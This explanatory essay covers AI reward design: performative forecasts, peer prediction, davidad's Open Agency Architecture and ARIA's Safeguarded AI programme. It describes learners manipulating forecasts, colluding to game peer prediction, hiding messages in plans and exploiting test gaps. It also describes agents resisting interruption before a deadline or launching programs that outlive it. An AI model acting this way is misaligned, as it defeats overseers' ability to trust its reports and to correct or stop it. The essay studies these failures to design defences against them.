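Publishing any of three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, makes that forecast true. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point* and count it as honest because it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it.

Under the quadratic rule, the AI expects a score of 0.91 from announcing that the probability of a run is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.76 from announcing 0.6. Its expected score is highest, at 0.946, when it announces that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, and it helps cause a run by raising the probability to 0.946.

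Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it brings about, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the two was 0.10. When there are only two outcomes, special scoring rules can make this distance as small as one likes, but they penalize equal mistakes very unevenly. To keep the distance below 0.01 when the event's probability can move as much as the forecast does, Oesterheld and colleagues' rule penalizes a small mistake near 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the distance arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules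 fail to deter manipulation, and constructs rules that do deter it in a model with audits.

Changing the training method is more promising than changing the rule. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training that takes the outcomes of the last forecast as given, moves the forecast towards them, and repeats. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. Both forecasts are honest and the training doesn't select between them by score, but it can still end in a panic.

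Some forecasts make themselves false, as when a warning that Covid cases will rise prompts measures that prevent the rise. In such cases, there may be no forecast that would come true. Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as the number of cases with social distancing and the number without it. If the forecast affects cases only through the measures, it can't change these conditional numbers. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so the forecaster can lie about the other, as the learner did about A.

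Boeken and colleagues therefore propose to stop rewarding predictability. In the quadratic rule's expected score, $p(1-p)$ comes from chance and $(q-p)^2$ from the learner's error. After at least two trials of the chosen action, the reward-setter can estimate the error term without bias and penalize only that. The learner then expects zero penalty whether it reports honestly and gets A or calls A hopeless and gets B, so it has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth about A.

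### When nobody ever sees the outcome

If the decision's effects take forty years to appear, the reward-setter has no outcome to compare with the forecast. *Peer prediction* uses other learners' reports instead. Suppose a design is as likely to be sound as faulty, and two learners inspect it separately, each reaching the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. A learner that finds the design sound should think there is a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance that the other one does too. A learner that finds it faulty should think there is only a 0.32 chance that the other finds it sound.

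The reward-setter can score the first learner without finding out whether the design is sound. It turns the first learner's verdict into a forecast of the second learner's verdict, either 0.68 or 0.32, and grades that forecast with the quadratic rule. If the second learner is honest, the first learner's expected reward is 0.78 for honesty and 0.65 for lying.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating and training language models. One model, the source, answers a question. Its score is how much the answer helps a second model, the expert, predict what a third model, the target, will say. In the pump example, the reward-setter would forecast 0.5 without a verdict and expect a score of 0.75. An honest verdict raises that expected score by 0.03, and a false one lowers it by 0.10. Ranking answers by how much they help the expert produces an evaluation or training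 data. The paper reports that the method resists deception by strong models even when supervision is weak.

The danger is that the two learners collude by calling every design sound. The forecast of 0.68 then always favors the verdict the other learner gives, and each earns 0.90 instead of 0.78. Neither would gain by becoming honest alone. If the reward-setter has many designs to check, it can remove the reward for this particular scheme. It could reward the learners for how often they agree about the same design, minus how often one's verdict on one design matches the other's verdict on a different design. Honest learners then earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, and learners that always say "sound" earn 1 − 1 = 0.

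But the learners could coordinate on something other than soundness. If both said "sound" whenever a design's name began with a letter from A to M, and half the designs had such names, they would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Language models trained on similar data could do something like this without communicating, because they might share a misconception or both predict what a human reviewer would say. The reward-setter would then be rewarding the same evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues described, with the second learner in the evaluator's place.

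### What a forecast cannot supply

Suppose the learner honestly forecasts that a loud pump will keep the water running with probability 0.9 and a quiet one with probability 0.6. Running water is worth 10 to the residents. The loud pump's noise reduces that value by either 1 or 4, and the reward-setter thinks both are equally likely. The loud pump's expected value is then either 8 or 5, and the quiet pump's is 6, so the choice still depends on how much the residents mind the noise, and only they can show that.

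The learner could also forecast what the residents will say. A scoring rule would give it a reason to report honestly that they will probably complain, provided the forecast didn't change their answers. But residents may complain about a pump they would rather keep, or say nothing about one they hate, so the reward-setter would still have to interpret the complaints.

A share in the outcome doesn't solve this, because the reward-setter sets the value of each share. If the reward-setter counts only the water, a share in the loud pump is worth 9 and a share in the quiet one 6. The learner will then recommend the loud pump, even if it has learned that the noise reduces that pump's value to the residents by 4, which makes the quiet one better for them.

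## Training inside a set of explicit world models

The learner recommended the loud pump because the reward-setter had left noise out of the value of a share. A reward-setter could try to prevent such omissions by writing down what might happen and what people want before training. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a complete design of this kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He wants an AI system that can help end the current period of extreme risk from AI without creating a catastrophic risk itself.

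The design separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. The game-playing program MuZero also plans inside a model it has learned, but nobody trained that model to be readable, whereas davidad's design requires people to understand the model.

### From models to rewards

AI services called *modellers* propose pieces of a formal world model, and experts review these pieces as programmers review code. Other services look for events that the model allows but that would surprise an expert. *Elicitors* help people state what they want in the model's terms, and some of them search for outcomes that meet every stated wish but that people would still hate. In the loud pump example, this search might find an outcome where the village has running water but the noise keeps people awake.

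Reinforcement learning then trains a policy inside the models. A simulator searches for ways the current policy could fail and adds them to the training, and a checker tries to prove limits on how badly the policy can do. If the stakeholders approve the result, they deploy it as a *top-level policy*, which writes reward specifications for narrow learners that do small tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), the learners train on small parts of the world model, simulated in more detail.

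The planner learns about the world only from the models, so it has no private evidence about pumps. A plan to tamper with a camera also earns it no reward, because the reward depends on what happens in the model, not on the footage.

The modellers, however, may know things that people don't. In the discussion of his proposal, davidad says that people can discard whatever they don't understand and plan with the rest. One commenter objected that a system that gains so much new understanding is already the kind that is hard to make safe. The reply was that modelling would mostly organize existing science, and that superhuman ingenuity would be needed for planning instead.

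A planner could still hide something in a plan, like the encrypted message in the picture of a cat. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends a successor to this design, suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The planner can then only submit the plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. When many answers are acceptable, as with cat pictures, the reward-setter could only limit how much information the planner's choice carries.

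### Why use a set of models

Suppose the reward-setter has three models of the pipes that a pump feeds, and can run the pump at full or low pressure.

| | New pipes | Worn pipes | Cracked pipes | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pressure | 10 | 9 | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Low pressure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Full pressure has the best average if the three models are equally likely, while low pressure has the best worst case. But if the cracked-pipes model had a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each, full pressure would average only 2.75. A reward-setter that has never inspected the pipes may have no good reason to prefer one set of probabilities to the other.

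Uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability is called *Knightian*. Kolly and Segerie give the example of financial markets, where a standard formula describes ordinary price movements but nobody can say how likely an unprecedented crash is.

To handle both kinds of uncertainty, davidad uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The design needs only its basic idea. The set $\mathcal{C}$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and the learner looks for the policy that solves

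$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\,U(\pi)\,]$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the desirability of what policy $\pi$ brings about. Within each distribution, the learner averages as usual. It takes the worst case only over the distributions. The minimum rule for reward models did this with scores, and Carroll's contracts did it with an agent's unknown actions.

Suppose the reward-setter assumes only that the probability of cracked pipes is at most $h$. The worst distribution for full pressure gives cracked pipes probability $h$ and worn pipes probability $1-h$, so full pressure is worth at least $9(1-h)-4h=9-13h$ on average.

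| Highest probability allowed for cracked pipes | Guaranteed average at full pressure | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.1 | Full pressure |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Low pressure |
| 1 | −4 | Low pressure |

The choice changes at $h = 5/13$, or about 0.38. The reward-setter still has to make a judgement about cracked pipes, but a rough upper limit is enough.

### When the set is too narrow or too wide

If nobody thinks of cracked pipes, full pressure has a guaranteed value of 9, but the proof holds only for the models in the set. The learner chooses full pressure, the pipes burst, and the result is worth −4.

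The design's *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can obtain a world model that they fully understand and that is accurate enough for the purpose. davidad expects that if any of the design's hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible if the modellers never manage to finish, but less so if they finish and have overlooked something.

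A set can also contain too many models. Suppose a cautious modeller adds one in which any pressure releases lead into the water, so that running the pump is worth −20. Leaving the pump off is worth 0 in this model and all the others, so it now has the best worst case. If the modeller then adds a model in which an earthquake makes every option worth −20, all the options tie on their worst case. For an initial period, davidad would score only the difference that the policy's own actions make. The earthquake then counts as 0 for every option, and leaving the pump off again has the best worst case.

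According to one commenter, the set must contain, for every harmful plan, a model in which the harm shows up, and at least one useful plan must do well in all the models. The commenter thought that if this was possible, a toy example should show it, and reported that davidad agreed and intended to produce one.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can support a guarantee without being precise. For instance, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it may be enough to check that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

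Critics doubt that such models can be both safe and useful in many fields. One commenter called the idea "risible", and another asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that covered every way an AI might exploit it. Even according to the defence, the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, though it does suit fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

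### Rules for what people want

The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can find a set of rules that a policy can follow and that make a catastrophe unlikely if it follows them. These rules need not describe everything people value. In an example from Kolly and Segerie, keeping the volume below 80 decibels protects your hearing even if you know nothing about music.

Many of the rules would forbid the AI from crossing boundaries such as the one around a person's body. An AI that followed these rules could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the body. Kolly and Segerie think that rules safe enough to use for a few weeks might be risky if used for decades.

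People will also disagree about which policy is best. A *bargaining solver* works out how good each policy is for each stakeholder and picks a compromise that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. In 2023, the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit that was planning a small prototype, proposed using Nash bargaining. This method selects the policy, or the lottery over policies, that maximizes

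$$\prod_i \big(U_i(\pi)-d_i\big)$$

where $U_i(\pi)$ is the value of the policy to stakeholder $i$ and $d_i$ is what that stakeholder would get without an agreement. The institute reported that davidad had written code for two parties, in which one of them, chosen at random, decides if they cannot agree.

For example, suppose farmers and residents value three arrangements as follows.

| | Farmers | Residents |
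|---|---|---|
| Loud pump | 10 | 2 |
| Quiet pump | 4 | 8 |
| Loud pump by day only | 8 | 7 |

If a coin toss decided who chose the pump, the farmers could expect 7 and the residents 5. Running the loud pump by day gives the farmers 1 more than this and the residents 2 more. The product of these gains is 2, which is higher than any other arrangement or lottery can achieve.

The solver needs both sides to report their values honestly, though. If the residents claimed that the daytime pump was worth only 4.5 to them, the solver would choose a lottery with about a 20 per cent chance of the quiet pump. The residents' expected value would then rise from 7 to 7.2, and the farmers' would fall from 8 to 7.2. As in the sale of the piano, each side can gain by misstating its values.

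Bargaining also deals with disagreement between people, which is different from uncertainty about what one person wants. If the residents don't know whether the noise will bother them a little or a lot, the solver has no reliable numbers. The successor framework allows a probability distribution over safety specifications, which could represent this uncertainty.

Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be and how much weight each would get, since countries, religions, companies and future generations all have some claim. They quote an answer from davidad, who accepts that somebody has to settle this separately, for example through citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. He hopes the prospect of a fair bargain would persuade rival developers to join a coalition instead of racing.

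### Rewards that turn negative after a deadline

The narrow learners' rewards turn negative if they keep running past a deadline. Suppose a learner has $T$ seconds to do a task and can earn between 0 and 1 per second. If it is still running afterwards, it loses $KT$. Let $P$ be the probability that it overruns. Its expected reward is then at most

$$T-P\,KT$$

A learner that is certain to stop on time gets at least 0. If stopping on time is possible, the best policy also gets at least 0, so its probability of overrunning, $P$, is at most $1/K$. With a limit of 60 seconds and $K=100$, the penalty for overrunning is 6,000, and the best policy overruns at most 1 per cent of the time. If the learner can stop on time without giving up any reward, the best policy never overruns.

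The deadline arrives whatever the learner does, so the learner cannot gain by persuading anyone to press a switch or preventing them from pressing it. Kolly and Segerie quote a description of the method as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. Before the deadline, the learner still has a reason to resist anyone who would interrupt its task. It might also start another program that has no deadline, if that program could help it earn more reward before its own deadline. If it were unsure that it would stop, it might take drastic precautions to make sure that it did.

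*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. This is meant to leave an agent with no preference about when it shuts down, and so no reason to resist interruption.

Kolly and Segerie suggest time limits of about a minute for narrow learners and a week for the top-level policy, after which people could start again if they didn't like the result. The 2022 proposal considered a limit of decades for the top-level policy. A limit that long would give people far fewer chances to correct the policy, and a powerful policy could do a lot of harm before its deadline.

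### Checking the policy, and the cost

The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* is that software will be able to prove, soon enough to be useful, how well a trained policy does in the worst case. One technique, *branch and bound*, divides the possible situations into groups and calculates a limit on how badly the policy could do in each. It sets aside the groups that are provably safe and divides the rest further. An AI system can suggest where to look first. Bad suggestions slow the proof but cannot make it wrong, so nobody has to trust that system.

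According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But checkers for policies trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a system with an advanced controller and a simpler, more cautious backup. The checker only has to confirm that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety, not that the policy is safe forever. If the checker can't confirm this, the backup takes over. A monitor can also hand control to the backup when real observations don't fit the model, which offers some protection against a set of world models that is too narrow.

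The models may be harder to produce than the proofs. Kolly and Segerie say that the plan would need almost all the capabilities of general AI, and that the major AI companies might have to stop building larger models for at least a year. They report that davidad believes the project would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

They also relay his view that the models need no physics below the level of quantum chemistry. A commenter with experience in that field replied that simulating a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Another commenter asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered software vulnerability. The reply was that the model could treat any action as dangerous unless it could rule out an exploit, which would teach the learner to prefer simple actions. This widens the set of models, and nobody knows how much useful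 work a policy could still do.

### What people have built

In 2023, Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that used infra-Bayesianism. They proposed starting with a version of the video game *Super Mario* and then trying electricity grids. In early experiments, the AI Objectives Institute simplified continuous models so that a checker could handle them, and it reported promising results when the models had few variables.

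The idea then became a government programme, *Safeguarded AI*, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In March 2024, davidad wrote that his plan for the programme had made most of the 2022 draft outdated. Two months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) presented a general framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's original plan to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. It gives balancing electricity grids and improving clinical trials as examples. The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams would work on safety guarantees for applications.

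ARIA has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a plan to train specialized AI systems for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says he would probably have selected no team for this work, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available.

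Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The plan moves £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Under the plan, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million of the programme's £59 million. An earlier project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those supply chains, and began working with companies on applications.

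Researchers are still developing the language for the models. Ammann wants it to represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many of the theory projects as active, but it lists a project led by Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, as closed.

The new tools could still provide better rewards. In the ARIA interview, davidad suggests that AI companies train models to write software with proofs that a small, trusted program can check. A learner can exploit a gap in a set of tests, but a proof has to cover every case. The learner could still exploit anything that people left out of the specification.

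Software is a favourable place to test the checking hypothesis, because a formal model can match a program much more closely than a village. People can also agree more easily that a program should not leak passwords than on how loud a pump may be. We will therefore learn little from the cybersecurity projects about whether people can write sufficient rules for a powerful AI, or bargain fairly over them. ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect society's values, and Ammann still lists bargaining with incomplete information about people's preferences as an open problem. The programme ends in 2027, and its current plan does not include training a top-level policy that would write rewards for other learners.
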